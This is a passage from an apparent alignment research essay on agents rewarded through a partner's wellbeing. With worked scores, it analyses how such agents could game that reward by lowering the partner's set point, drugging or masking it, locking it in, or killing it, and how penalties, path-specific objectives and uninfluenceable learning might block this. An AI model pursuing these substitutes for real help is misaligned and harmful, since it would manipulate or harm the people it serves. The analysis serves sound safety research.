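Later experiments made it harder to explain helping as a response to noise. *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason, 2011) showed that rats learn to open a tube that holds a trapped cagemate. The trapped rats gave alarm calls too rarely for the calls to be a likely reason. In *Helping Behavior in Rats When an Escape Alternative Is Present* (2019), Carvalheiro and colleagues let the free rat retreat into a dark compartment, which rats prefer to bright, open spaces. Nearly all the rats still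 learned to free their cagemate, but they took longer than rats without a retreat. This fits a mixture of motives, though a wish for company could also explain why a rat opens the tube.

### Why people don't always look away

People often avoid others' suffering before it can affect them. In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, Zaki argues that people partly choose how much to empathize, and that they avoid situations that provoke empathy when empathizing would be very expensive or distressing. In a 1994 study he cites, Shaw, Batson and Todd let students choose between two versions of a homeless man's appeal. Students who knew that a demanding request for help was coming were less likely to choose the more moving version.

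People sometimes avoid empathy even when they don't expect to have to help. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), Cameron and colleagues repeatedly let people choose between describing someone in a photograph and feeling what that person was feeling. People usually chose to describe, though neither option obliged them to help. They also found empathy more effortful, and the preference disappeared when the experimenters led them to believe they were good at empathy. Some avoidance that looks like an escape from distress may therefore be an escape from mental effort, which the coupling formula leaves out.

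In *Social drives 1*, Steven Byrnes asks why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, since he argues that sympathy also gives people a reason to look away. They can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than a person, or as actually doing fine. In a coupled agent, the first three would resemble a lower coupling weight, and the last would be a false estimate of the partner's state.

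Byrnes again cites the wish for approval as part of the explanation. He also suggests that anxiety draws attention back to its cause, and that people love their friends and like to think about other people. Zaki adds that lonely people pay closer attention to what others feel, and that people empathize more when they think their peers do.

Byrnes's own account of blame suggests that wanting approval only weakly discourages an agent from avoiding its partner altogether. People judge how sympathetic someone is mostly by watching them interact with a person in need. Someone who meets a sufferer and then walks off looks callous, but someone who was never there gives no evidence either way. An agent that wanted approval would therefore have a reason to stay once it had met someone in need, and sometimes a reason to avoid meeting them at all.

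### Coupling to what the agent believes

Byrnes also thinks that sympathy responds to beliefs as well as sights, and he uses fear of a spider to explain why. If fear depended only on seeing the spider, a person would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. The brain therefore needs to produce a real unpleasant signal when a person merely believes that a spider is nearby.

In his earlier *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes sketches how this could work. While a person is looking at a spider, a predictor in the brain learns which thoughts go with alarm. When the person only imagines or remembers the spider, the predictor can still trigger alarm but stops learning, so closing one's eyes doesn't teach it that the danger has gone. The same mechanism would let the thought of an absent friend trigger sympathy. Byrnes is confident that the brain has such predictors, but he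 calls his examples of specific social instincts speculative.

A designer can copy the general idea by giving the agent a persistent estimate of the partner's state and calculating the deviation term from that estimate, whether or not the partner is in view. The agent then remains uncomfortable after it leaves, which is the effect described in the objection about thinking of Elaine after leaving the room.

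An agent that keeps its last observation of its partner also has to let that estimate worsen while the partner is out of sight, at least as fast as an unfed body would. Suppose the agent in the worked model feeds its partner once, sees it at an energy of 9, and leaves with an effort of 1. The partner soon drops back to 4. If the stored estimate stays at 9, this plan scores 17.3, which is better than feeding the partner permanently. If the estimate worsens as required, the same plan scores only 1.6.

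If the agent leaves without feeding the partner, keeping the estimate correctly at 4 reduces the score from 17.9 to −0.1, because the agent has made the effort of walking and gained nothing. If the estimate instead falls by one unit per step until it reaches 0, the score for leaving is about −27.

The agent could still benefit by deleting the estimate, so the designer would have to store it where the agent can't change it. If the partner dies, the separation is permanent, and the agent's score depends on the absence rule.

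### Watching the partner constantly

An agent has a reason to keep looking at its partner if its estimate of the partner's state worsens whenever it doesn't look. Suppose a partner can feed itself and always stays at 9, but the agent's estimate falls by one unit for each step it doesn't look. After one such step, the estimate is 8 and the deviation term is 2. Looking corrects the estimate to 9 and reduces the term to 0.5. The agent will therefore look at every step if looking takes an effort of less than 1.5, even though the partner never needs anything. Stronger coupling makes this worse because the limit is 3w, so raising the coupling weight w from 0.5 to 2 raises the limit from 1.5 to 6.

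Such an agent looks because it can expect good news. People who feel empathy seem to behave differently. Batson and Shaw describe two experiments in which participants heard from a person in need, then chose whether to hear from that person again or from someone else. Participants were told that experts put the chance of a substantial improvement at 20%, 50% or 80%. Participants with high empathy chose the person in need more often than participants with low empathy, and better odds of improvement did not steadily increase their interest.

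The designer could try to remove the pessimism by using the agent's best single guess about the partner. With a squared drive, this creates the opposite problem, in which the agent is better off not looking. Suppose the partner's energy is equally likely to be 8 or 10. The best guess is 9, which gives a deviation term of 0.5. If the agent looks, it will find either 8, with a term of 2, or 10, with a term of 0, so looking doubles the expected term to 1.

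A better choice is to average the drive over every state the agent thinks possible, instead of calculating the drive at the average state. In this example, the term is then 1 before the agent looks and 1 on average afterwards. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, looking brings neither relief nor distress on average, so the agent has no incentive to stay ignorant or to watch the partner constantly. It has a reason to look only when it might learn something that would help it act.

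It is hard to guarantee that an agent's beliefs about an absent partner are accurate. The agent gets little feedback about a partner it never sees, and reward could train it to believe that absent partners are well, as people sometimes persuade themselves that someone who is suffering is fine. The designer would need to train these beliefs only on how well they predict later observations of the partner, and make sure the agent gets such observations.

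### Keeping the partner from leaving

The partner can also be the one to leave. Suppose the self-feeding partner wants to move somewhere the agent can't see it, and would stay at 9 there too. With the pessimistic estimate, the agent would imagine the partner starving, and its deviation term would climb from 0.5 to 50. The agent could instead lock the door, which takes a one-off effort of 1, and watch the partner, which takes an effort of 1 per step. Locking the door scores about 28 points better for the agent than letting the partner go, though the partner gains nothing. This is more than the agent gained by feeding a starving partner in the original model.

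Accurate beliefs would remove this particular incentive, because the agent would know that its partner was safe. But the agent would still have an incentive to lock in a partner whose new life carried some risk. If the partner had a 90% chance of being at 9 after leaving and a 10% chance of being at 4, the expected deviation term would be 2.25. If the agent locked the door, the partner would stay at 9 and the term would be 0.5. Even after the effort of locking the door, the agent would be better off by 1.65.

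## Eliminating the partner

A partner that moves away still has an energy level that the agent can estimate, but a dead partner has none, so the deviation term then depends entirely on the designer's rule for absent partners. In the worked model, killing the partner scored 17.9 because the term dropped to zero when the partner died. The designer could instead freeze the term at its last value, end the episode, or apply a penalty by treating the dead partner's drive as fixed at some number M.

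The table compares these absence rules in the worked model, where killing takes a one-off effort of 1.

| Absence rule | Kill the hungry partner at once | Feed it once, then kill it | Keep feeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the term to zero | 17.9 | 17.76 | 16.5 |
| Freeze the term at its last value | −0.1 | 17.31 | 16.5 |
| End the episode | −1 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Charge a penalty, with M = 10 | 12.9 | 13.26 | 16.5 |

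### Dropping the term to zero

A drive is never negative, so the best possible term for a living partner is zero. Under this rule, a dead partner is at least as good for the agent as one in perfect health, and better than one with any need.

This puts contented partners at risk as well as starving ones. The self-feeding partner that stays at 9 needs no help from the agent, but killing it would improve the agent's score by 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains by killing any partner that would otherwise stay more than about 0.45 units below its set point. At 0.99, this threshold falls to 0.14 units.

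In the food-sharing world of Yoshida and Man, even a well-fed (High) Partner has a drive of −ln 0.95, or about 0.051, which adds 0.026 to the Possessor's drive. A Possessor that could remove the Partner without effort would therefore gain from doing so even if the Partner were never hungry. It would still gain if the designer subtracted 0.051 from the drive so that High counted as zero, because a living Partner can drop to Low and raise the Possessor's drive again.

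A programmer can set the absence rule to zero without deliberately choosing it, by adding up the drives of all living partners and deleting partners from the list when they die.

### Freezing the last value

If the term stays where it was at the partner's death, killing a starving partner is useless to the agent, which would carry the 18 forever. The agent does better to feed the partner first. One meal brings the term down to 0.5. If the agent kills the partner at the next step, its drive is 1.5 at the first step, 1.5 at the second and 0.5 from then on:

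18 − 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 / 0.1) = 17.31

This beats the 16.5 for continued care because killing preserves the effect of the one meal for good.

So freezing the term protects the partner while it suffers but endangers it once it is well. The rule also gives the agent a reason to kill the partner before any decline the agent can't prevent. If an unfed partner loses one unit of energy per step and the agent has no food, doing nothing scores about −27, while killing the partner when its energy is 4 scores −0.1. The same reasoning applies to a healthy partner that will one day grow old, though some people would call killing the starving one mercy.

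### Ending the episode

In Yoshida and Man's worlds, the end of the episode carries no separate penalty. To see which absence rule it amounts to, suppose that the episode ends at step T. The agent's total reward (leaving out β) is then

(D_0 − D_1) + γ(D_1 − D_2) + … + γ^(T−1)(D_T−1 − D_T)

Now suppose that the world continued after step T with the total drive stuck at D_T. Each further reward would be a multiple of D_T − D_T, which is zero, so the total would be the same. Ending the episode is therefore equivalent to freezing the total drive, the agent's own part included, at its last value forever. (This assumes that the learning algorithm counts everything after the end as worth zero, which is the usual treatment when an agent dies.)

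Only the Partner's state at death can deter the Possessor from neglecting the Partner. In the food-sharing world, starvation fixes the deviation term at about 1.5, but a sudden death while the Partner is High would fix it at only 0.026. If accidents in the two-dimensional field killed healthy agents, a coupled agent would have no reason to prevent those accidents.

The agent isn't rewarded for its own survival either. Yoshida and Man's worlds have no button that ends the episode, but if the food-sharing world had one, the best action when both agents are High would be to press it. The total drive is then 0.077, the lowest value possible, and any future would include steps with a higher drive. Yoshida and Man measured success by how long both agents stayed alive, but they rewarded the Possessor for falls in drive, so an agent that used the button optimally would earn the most reward and have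 the shortest episodes.

In the worked model, feeding the partner once and then killing it ties with continued care at 16.5, because the effort of killing freezes along with everything else. Any method of killing that took less effort than feeding would beat continued care.

### Choosing a penalty for death

With a penalty, the deviation term becomes w × M when the partner dies and stays there. Killing leaves the agent with that term plus 0.1 for its one-off effort. Caring for the partner leaves 1 for the continuing effort plus w × k, where k is the partner's squared deviation under care. Care therefore wins when

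M > k + 0.9/w

In the worked model, k is 1 and w is 0.5, so M must exceed 2.8, which is surprisingly low. A living partner with a drive of 2.8 would be less than two units short of its set point, so the agent only has to treat death as equivalent to a mild but permanent hunger.

Stronger coupling makes the partner safer here because it lowers the penalty needed to deter elimination. At w = 2, a penalty M above 1.45 is enough. The required penalty rises with the effort of care, though. If looking after the partner took an effort of 5 per step, M would have to exceed 10.8, so a penalty that protects healthy partners could fail to protect chronically ill ones.

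Any finite penalty also sets a level of incurable suffering above which the agent prefers to kill. If nothing the agent does can change the partner's squared deviation d, killing wins when

d > M + 0.1/w

At M = 10, that means a partner more than about 3.2 units short. The designer may want such a level to exist. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being bedridden, or relying on a feeding tube to live, as worse than death. The patients were judging conditions they imagined, and people who live with those conditions may think differently. Sotala and Gloor also point to people who have chosen euthanasia where it is legal. Those people decided for themselves, whereas a coupled agent would apply the same M to everyone.

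Discounting creates a further danger, because the agent gives less weight to a recovery the longer it takes. Suppose M is 50 and the partner falls ill. Its energy stays at 0 for a while, but if left alone it would recover completely and live indefinitely in perfect health. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent would rather kill the partner than wait if the illness lasts seven steps or more. At 0.99, the threshold is about 70 steps.

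A designer could avoid these results by making M enormous, but the agent would then refuse to let the partner take any risk of death. Suppose the partner is stuck at 4 and an operation would cure it permanently, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing it. Ignoring effort, the agent accepts the operation only if M is below 36,000. If M were a million, the risk of death would count for 500, while the operation could remove only 18. An agent with such a penalty would also keep a partner alive at an energy of 0 for as long as it could, whatever the partner wanted. If M is infinite, every option is infinitely bad when the partner is mortal, so the formula cannot rank them.

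### The ruler with the painless weapon

Negative utilitarianism, the ethical theory that the right act is whichever one leaves the least suffering, has the same structure as the zero rule. Karl Popper had proposed something close to it, that we aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied by imagining a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so under negative utilitarianism the ruler has a duty to use the weapon.

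Smart applies the argument to single murders too. Painless killing would benefit the victim, and even a somewhat painful method might be justified, since most people would suffer more from future illness and toothache than from a brief stabbing. The victim's family would grieve, but on this theory they ought to be glad for him. In a group of agents coupled to one another under the zero rule, the survivors would feel only relief when one of them died.

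Popper also had a principle against tyranny, which might hold the ruler back. Smart thinks we can justify that principle by the misery tyranny causes in the long run, but if the ruler uses the weapon, no one will be left to suffer. The designer of a coupled agent faces the same difficulty. The partner's future suffering can deter the agent from starving or frightening it, because that suffering will enter the agent's drive, but it can't deter the agent from killing the partner, because a dead partner doesn't suffer.

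Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defends negative utilitarianism by comparing it with traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from well-being. He argues that the traditional theory also implies that people should kill everyone in some situations, for example when they could replace the present population with a happier one. He finds killing to make room for extra happiness worse than killing to prevent something bad, which he considers among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal.

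That is a fair point in favour of killing an incurable partner. It is much less convincing for the self-feeding partner at 9, whom the agent would kill to remove a permanent deviation term of 0.5. Knutsson also argues only that people who reject negative utilitarianism because of the weapon have no grounds for preferring the traditional theory, which is little help to a designer who wants an agent that does neither kind of killing.

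Some utilitarians answer that a good person would develop habits and rules that prevent killing, even though the theory judges acts by their results. Knutsson thinks this reply fails for both theories, because the killing would still be right by their own standards, and someone in power might do best by being prepared to kill when enough was at stake. A designer has more freedom than a moral philosopher and can forbid killing without claiming that the ban follows from the drive.

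Knutsson goes further and denies that positive well-being exists. When he examines his own best moments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call above neutral. He accepts that other people describe their experience differently and doubts that argument can settle the matter. Whether or not he is right about people, his view fits the homeostatic drive fairly well, because the drive can fall to zero but no lower. The formula therefore cannot represent what a partner in perfect health would lose by dying.

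### A preference for staying alive

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) reaches a similar view by considering preferences. He argues for what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all. As quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

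If a partner's only preference were to have its energy at 10, this would be the zero rule. But most people also want to go on living, and killing them frustrates that preference even if they never feel it. Sotala and Gloor describe a family of views, Fehige's among them, on which never existing isn't bad in itself but being killed against one's wishes is. The homeostatic formula doesn't capture this distinction because it includes only the partner's internal variables, and a wish to stay alive is not one of them.

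A designer could take the partner's wishes into account by applying the penalty M only when the partner wanted to live. A patient in hopeless pain could then ask to die, while another in the same condition who wanted to continue would be safe. This is better than having the agent kill every partner whose suffering reaches a fixed level. However, it fails for partners that have no concept of their own death, which may include many animals. It also gives the agent a reason to change the partner's mind, because in the worked model a partner that no longer wanted to live would be worth 1.4 more to the agent dead than in continued care. The wish to live would therefore need the same protection from the agent's influence as a set point.

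Antifrustrationism also has an unwelcome consequence for new lives. Sotala and Gloor note that, on Fehige's view, adding a life is neutral only if it contains no frustrated preferences, and in every realistic case it makes things worse. A coupled agent would reach the same conclusion, because a newborn partner that needed the usual care would add 1.5 to the agent's drive at every step. A penalty for death doesn't change this, because preventing a birth causes no death.

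### A positive value for a living partner

Smart's remedy was to count the enjoyment in the lives that the weapon would destroy. For a coupled agent, this means giving a living partner a positive value v, so that it contributes

w × (D_partner − v)

while it lives and nothing after its death. The total drive can now be negative, which does no harm because the reward depends only on changes.

With a single partner, this is equivalent to the penalty for death. Adding w × v to every step, before and after the death, does not change how the options compare. The contribution becomes the ordinary deviation term while the partner is alive and w × v afterwards, so v plays the same role as M. Care scores better than killing when v is above 2.8, but killing still scores better if incurable suffering is severe enough.

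The two remedies differ once the agent can create partners. If v is 10, each new partner that the agent keeps at 9 lowers the drive by 4.5 and takes an effort of 1, for a net gain of 3.5 per step. The agent would keep adding partners until some resource ran out.

Suppose that food runs out first. There is enough to maintain energy levels that add up to 36, and the agent shares it equally among n partners. Leaving out effort and the coupling weight, the total value of the partners is

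n × (v − (10 − 36/n)²) = 720 − (100 − v) × n − 1296/n

The agent picks the number of partners that makes this largest.

| Value of a living partner (v) | Best number of partners | Energy of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 64 | 6 | 6 |
| 84 | 9 | 4 |
| 96 | 18 | 2 |
| 100 | No limit | Approaches 0 |

At v = 84, the agent prefers nine partners at an energy of 4 to four partners at 9. Each of the nine is as hungry as the partner the agent was supposed to rescue in the original model. At v = 100, even a partner with almost no energy is worth slightly more than no partner, so every partner the agent adds raises the total. This is a small version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes his statement of it, that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger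 population with lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal.

The squared drive gives partners some protection because it weights severe hunger heavily, and at low values of v the agent keeps few partners and feeds them well. But a low v also makes the agent more willing to kill them. At v = 10, it would kill an incurable partner that was 3.2 units short, while at v = 84 the partner would have to be about 9.2 units short. The designer can't increase the protection against killing without also increasing the number of hungry partners the agent wants.

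A low v can also lead the agent to kill partners when food is scarce. If five partners already share the 36 units, each has 7.2. When v is 10, killing one and sharing its food among the other four lowers the agent's drive by 12.6. A death penalty of 10 would give the same result, and the penalty would have to be about 35 to prevent the killing.

Replacement is a worse problem for positive value, because no choice of v solves it. Suppose a partner is permanently at 7 and the agent could kill it and create another that stays at 9. The agent loses v with the old partner and regains it with the new one, so v cancels out. The agent's drive falls by 4, as the weighted deviation drops from 4.5 to 0.5, in return for two brief efforts. According to Knutsson, Dale Jamieson raised the corresponding objection to traditional utilitarianism in 1984. In Knutsson's most extreme version, the theory recommends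 killing everyone in a paradise with no suffering if their replacements would be slightly happier.

The penalty M for a partner's death works better here, because the agent incurs it for the old partner and receives no credit for the new one. However, it gives the agent an incentive to prevent births. A designer might try to avoid both problems by counting only the partners that exist when the agent starts work. The agent would then have no reason to create partners or prevent births, but it could let a newborn starve, because its drive would never include the newborn.

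If newborns do count, the designer has to make their arrival neutral. Sotala and Gloor quote the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who says it is remarkably difficult to turn this kind of neutrality into an acceptable theory, and the worked model shows part of the reason. Crediting the agent with 1.5 per step for each newborn would cancel the 1.5 that caring for it adds to the drive. If the credit is fixed, an agent that finds an easier way to provide care will gain from every birth and start multiplying partners again. If the credit instead matches whatever the newborn adds to the drive, including its hunger, the two always cancel and the agent has no reason to feed it.

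## Limiting which causal paths count

Each remedy so far, such as anchoring the set point, deals with one substitute for help. A designer could instead leave the drive unchanged and limit which consequences of an action the agent gets credit for. Feeding the partner and drugging it both lower the deviation term, but they do so by different causal routes, so the designer can credit one and not the other.

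### A diagram of the agent's incentives

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's decision, another for the utility it tries to maximize, and the rest for the variables between them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent could benefit from controlling.

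For a coupled agent that judges its partner by expression, the intended route runs from the agent's action to food, then to the partner's energy, the signal, the deviation term and finally the agent's utility. Other routes join it along the way:

- A drug changes the partner's energy without food.
- A mask changes the signal without changing the energy.
- An alteration moves the set point, which feeds into the deviation term directly.
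- Leaving or killing changes the partner's presence, which determines whether the term applies at all.

There is also an arrow from every action to the agent's own energy, because actions take effort.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive with a thought experiment. The agent takes its best action, but one variable takes the value it would have had under some other action, while everything else stays the same. If this would change the agent's expected utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable. In the worked model, moving the partner's set point to 4 scores 17.9. If the agent made the same effort but the set point stayed at 10, as it would under inaction, the score would be −0.1. The agent therefore gains 18 by controlling the set point.

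They also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility, a condition anyone can check by eye. The set point, the signal and the partner's presence all lie on such a chain, but so do food and energy. The diagram also can't show which incentive is strongest, so a designer still needs numbers like those in the worked model.

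An earlier definition in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) counted every variable the agent would like to control if it could. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objects that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring this about. The distinction between wanting to control a variable and being able to control it also applies to Yoshida and Man's experiments. Their Possessors would have gained from lowering a hungry Partner's set point, but none of their actions could change it. Adding a single action that could do so might have created the incentive.

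### Crediting only the permitted paths

A designer often can't remove a causal link from the world, but can remove it from the model that scores the agent's actions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how.

The designer first picks out the "delicate" variables, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to write a good reward for these variables, and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. The designer then chooses a default course of action and predicts how the delicate variables would develop under it. This prediction is the reference, and it must not depend on the action the agent is considering. The agent scores each possible action by simulating its effects on everything else, while the delicate variables follow the reference. At the next decision, the agent makes a new prediction from the current state.

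Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 because the ice cream mostly melts on the way. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to take the short way. If the person's position is delicate and the reference keeps them on the path, pushing them gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

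In the worked model, suppose the reference keeps the partner's set point at 10 and keeps the partner alive, in range and free of drugs and masks.

| Option | Plain score | Score along permitted paths |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the partner | 0 | 0 |
| Help | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Move the set point | 17.9 | −0.1 |
| Sedate the partner | 17.75 | −0.25 |
| Leave | 17.9 | −0.1 |
| Eliminate the partner | 17.9 | −0.1 |

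This is the first remedy under which helping beats all the substitutes at once. It also prevents the agent from feeding the partner once and then killing it to preserve the result. That plan scored 17.31 when the deviation term froze at death, but it scores only 1.6 here because the reference partner stays alive and gets hungry again.

The method also avoids the lock-in that a permanent anchor causes. If the partner's set point falls to 6 with age, the next reference starts at 6. However, the next reference also includes changes the agent caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested an ice-cream agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. After it pushed the person into the river by chance, it took the short way on purpose. Similarly, a coupled agent that accidentally lowered its partner's set point to 4 would stop feeding the partner.

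*MONA* (2025) removes incentives according to time instead. Its agent optimizes only the current step, and an overseer's approval represents the longer-term consequences. The agent therefore has a control incentive only on the state its action immediately produces, rather than on every later state as an ordinary agent does. Approval could get a coupled agent to start walking towards distant food, which a simple short-sighted agent would never do. MONA would also prevent the agent from planning to wear down a partner's appetite over many steps, unless the overseer approved of each one. But in the worked model the alteration takes effect in one step, and an agent with no interest in the future still does 0.5 better by moving the set point than by helping. To prevent this, the overseer would have to recognize the alteration and disapprove of it.

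### Separating food from drugs

The scores above depend on how the designer cuts the paths. Declaring the partner's energy delicate because drugs act on it would be simpler, but it would also remove the credit for feeding the partner, since food acts on energy too. With the energy held at its reference value of 4, feeding would score −1 because it would still take effort. Holding the signal at its reference value would have the same result in an agent that judges the partner by its expression.

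The designer therefore has to cut individual arrows without fixing the variables. Farquhar and colleagues base their method on Judea Pearl's definition of path-specific effects, which allows this. The model computes the partner's energy from the food it actually receives and the drugs it would have received under the default. It then computes the partner's expression from that energy, without any mask the agent has added.

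Limiting which causal paths count makes the objective depend on the route to an outcome, which the plain coupling formula could not do. It also gives some meaning to rules about motive, like the one against sedating nursing-home residents for convenience. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention for artificial agents and shows that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If the drug's effect on the partner doesn't count toward the agent's objective, the agent can still sedate the partner, but not in order to lower its own drive.

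However, the designer has to decide which causal routes to permit and which to exclude. If a sedative is mixed into soup, the model has to treat the drug and the nutrients as separate causes. The designer would also have to permit some drugs, such as insulin for a diabetic partner, and other medical treatment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide the world into variables in real settings. An agent that can choose among thousands of substances will probably find one that the designer has misclassified.

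### Side effects and hidden clues

Removing the agent's incentive to change a variable also removes its incentive to leave the variable alone. Suppose the agent can give its partner either the usual food or a rich food that takes half the effort but permanently raises the partner's set point to 11. Either food keeps the partner's energy at 9.

| Food | Plain score | Score with the set-point path cut |
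|---|---|---|
| Ordinary food | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Rich food | 15.5 | 17 |

Rich food raises the partner's set point, which leaves the partner hungrier, so the plain formula favours ordinary food. The path-specific objective excludes this rise and favours rich food. The agent then makes its partner needier even though it has no incentive to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate variables are "stable", meaning that an agent is unlikely to damage them by accident. They tested it in a simulated recommender system where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy. It did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The cocaine model suggests that set points may be just as unstable.

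Another problem arises when the agent has to learn how its actions affect its score. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) consider a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive mace. The player loses, decides that the mace is better than a cheaper sword, and buys one. To remove the incentive to arrange such matches, a designer might have the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed.

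But the match also teaches the player how to use a mace. The system has no data on players who learn this without coming to prefer the mace, so it can't determine which of the two changes leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the knowledge, it will keep recommending the same match.

The same could happen to a coupled agent that learned to predict its deviation term from experience. If a partner with a lowered set point also begs less, the agent might learn to treat less begging as the cause of its relief. Cutting the path through the set point would then not remove the incentive to lower it. Computing the term directly from the partner's energy and set point would avoid this, but the agent may need to infer the energy from begging.

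In the comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post, one of the researchers behind the diagrams agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the term "control incentive" to make this clearer.

No one appears to have trained a coupled agent with a path-specific objective. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem, regardless of how it is described. An experiment would therefore have to check the agent's behaviour as well as the causal diagram. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, offers a suitable design that compares two permitted actions, one useful for the agent's task and one useless. A similar experiment could offer a coupled agent two sedatives, only one of which lowers the deviation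 term. If the training had worked, the agent would use that one no more often than the other.

### Choosing the default

Inaction, the obvious default for the agent, can lead to bad outcomes when the partner depends on the agent. Suppose the partner will die at the next step unless the agent feeds it, and the deviation term drops to zero at death. Under the inaction default, the reference partner is dead from the next step on. Feeding the real partner then scores 17 and not feeding it scores 18, so the agent lets it die.

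Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the reference. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the delicate variables usually develop, or hold them at a fixed state, such as the present one. Simulating regular feeding or holding the present state would keep the reference partner alive, and help would again score 16.5. Holding the present state requires the least knowledge, but it misses changes already under way, such as growth. Simulating a feeding policy would include those changes, but the designer would need to know what good care looks like.

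All three also require a causal model. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't measure path-specific effects. Once a partner has been fed and drugged, no one can observe what its energy would have been with the food alone. The agent has to calculate this, so the accuracy of its model of the partner's body limits how good its choices can be.

### Learning what the partner needs

So far the partner's set point has been a known number, but a real agent would often have to learn it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what to value while acting on it. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking earns 10 and medicine earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom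 to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning riggable.

In a small simulation of this problem, they also found that an agent might avoid learning. Both parents would have said doctor, but until the agent asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right. It took the banker's money without asking, for an apparent score of 4.9, but it scored −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. A coupled agent that treated an unexamined partner as only half likely to be hungry could avoid examining it for the same reason.

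Learning is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change what it expects to learn on average. Unriggable learning still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two partners the agent will meet. One needs an energy of 10 and has 4, while the other needs 4 and has 10. Before the flip, the agent can arrange to swap the two set points. Each set point is still equally likely, so the learning is unriggable, but the deviation term falls from 18 to 0 whichever partner the agent meets, without any change in either partner's energy. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example in which a chess player arranges to be rewarded for losing.

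Their stronger condition, *uninfluenceable* learning, rules this out. The right answer must depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can't affect, so the agent can discover the answer but not create it. They suggest achieving this with a counterfactual. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it could write its own. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximize what someone *would* have written if nobody had turned it on.

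For a coupled agent, this means learning the set point the partner would have had without the agent. Farquhar and colleagues treat the proposal as a special case of their own. It has the same difficulty with defaults, and it also conflicts with letting the partner approve changes to its anchor. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. A designer has to choose between an agent that can't influence what it learns and one that people can easily correct.

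### Acting across the partner's boundary

A path-specific objective that permits the food route also permits force-feeding. An agent that ties its partner down and tube-feeds it raises the partner's energy through food, so the agent gets full credit. To exclude force-feeding, the objective would have to account for the partner's own part in the process.

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* offers a way to describe that part. He divides the world into an environment, the inside of a living system, and a boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part, which includes perceptions and through which the environment affects the system, and an active part, which includes actions and through which the system affects the environment. Together they form an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside. Someone who knew the system's full state,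 including its perceptions, would learn almost nothing more about what it will do next by looking at the environment.

Critch calls any remaining direct influence from outside "infiltration". A designer could forbid it and let the coupled agent affect its partner only through the passive boundary. The agent could then put food in front of the partner, who would see it and decide whether to eat. Injecting glucagon or editing the set point would bypass that decision. Critch does accept some crossings, and imagines two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA, each opening up according to its own decision rule. Surgery on a consenting patient would presumably be acceptable too.

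This is a useful addition to the path-specific objective because it rules out force-feeding without banning every drug. It doesn't replace the objective, though, because leaving a hungry partner crosses no boundary, and neither does holding a picture of a smiling face in front of it. Lies and persuasion enter through perception, as honest advice does, so an agent could still talk its partner into wanting less. A spiked drink is a harder case because the partner decides to swallow it but doesn't know what it contains.

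The agent would also have to find the boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests using causal discovery, which infers causes from data. Its author asked a researcher in the field whether this could find agents in the real world, and remembers the answer as roughly "yeah possibly". Even a known boundary may be hard to track, because a partner that moves around doesn't stay within one fixed set of places.

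### Penalizing side effects

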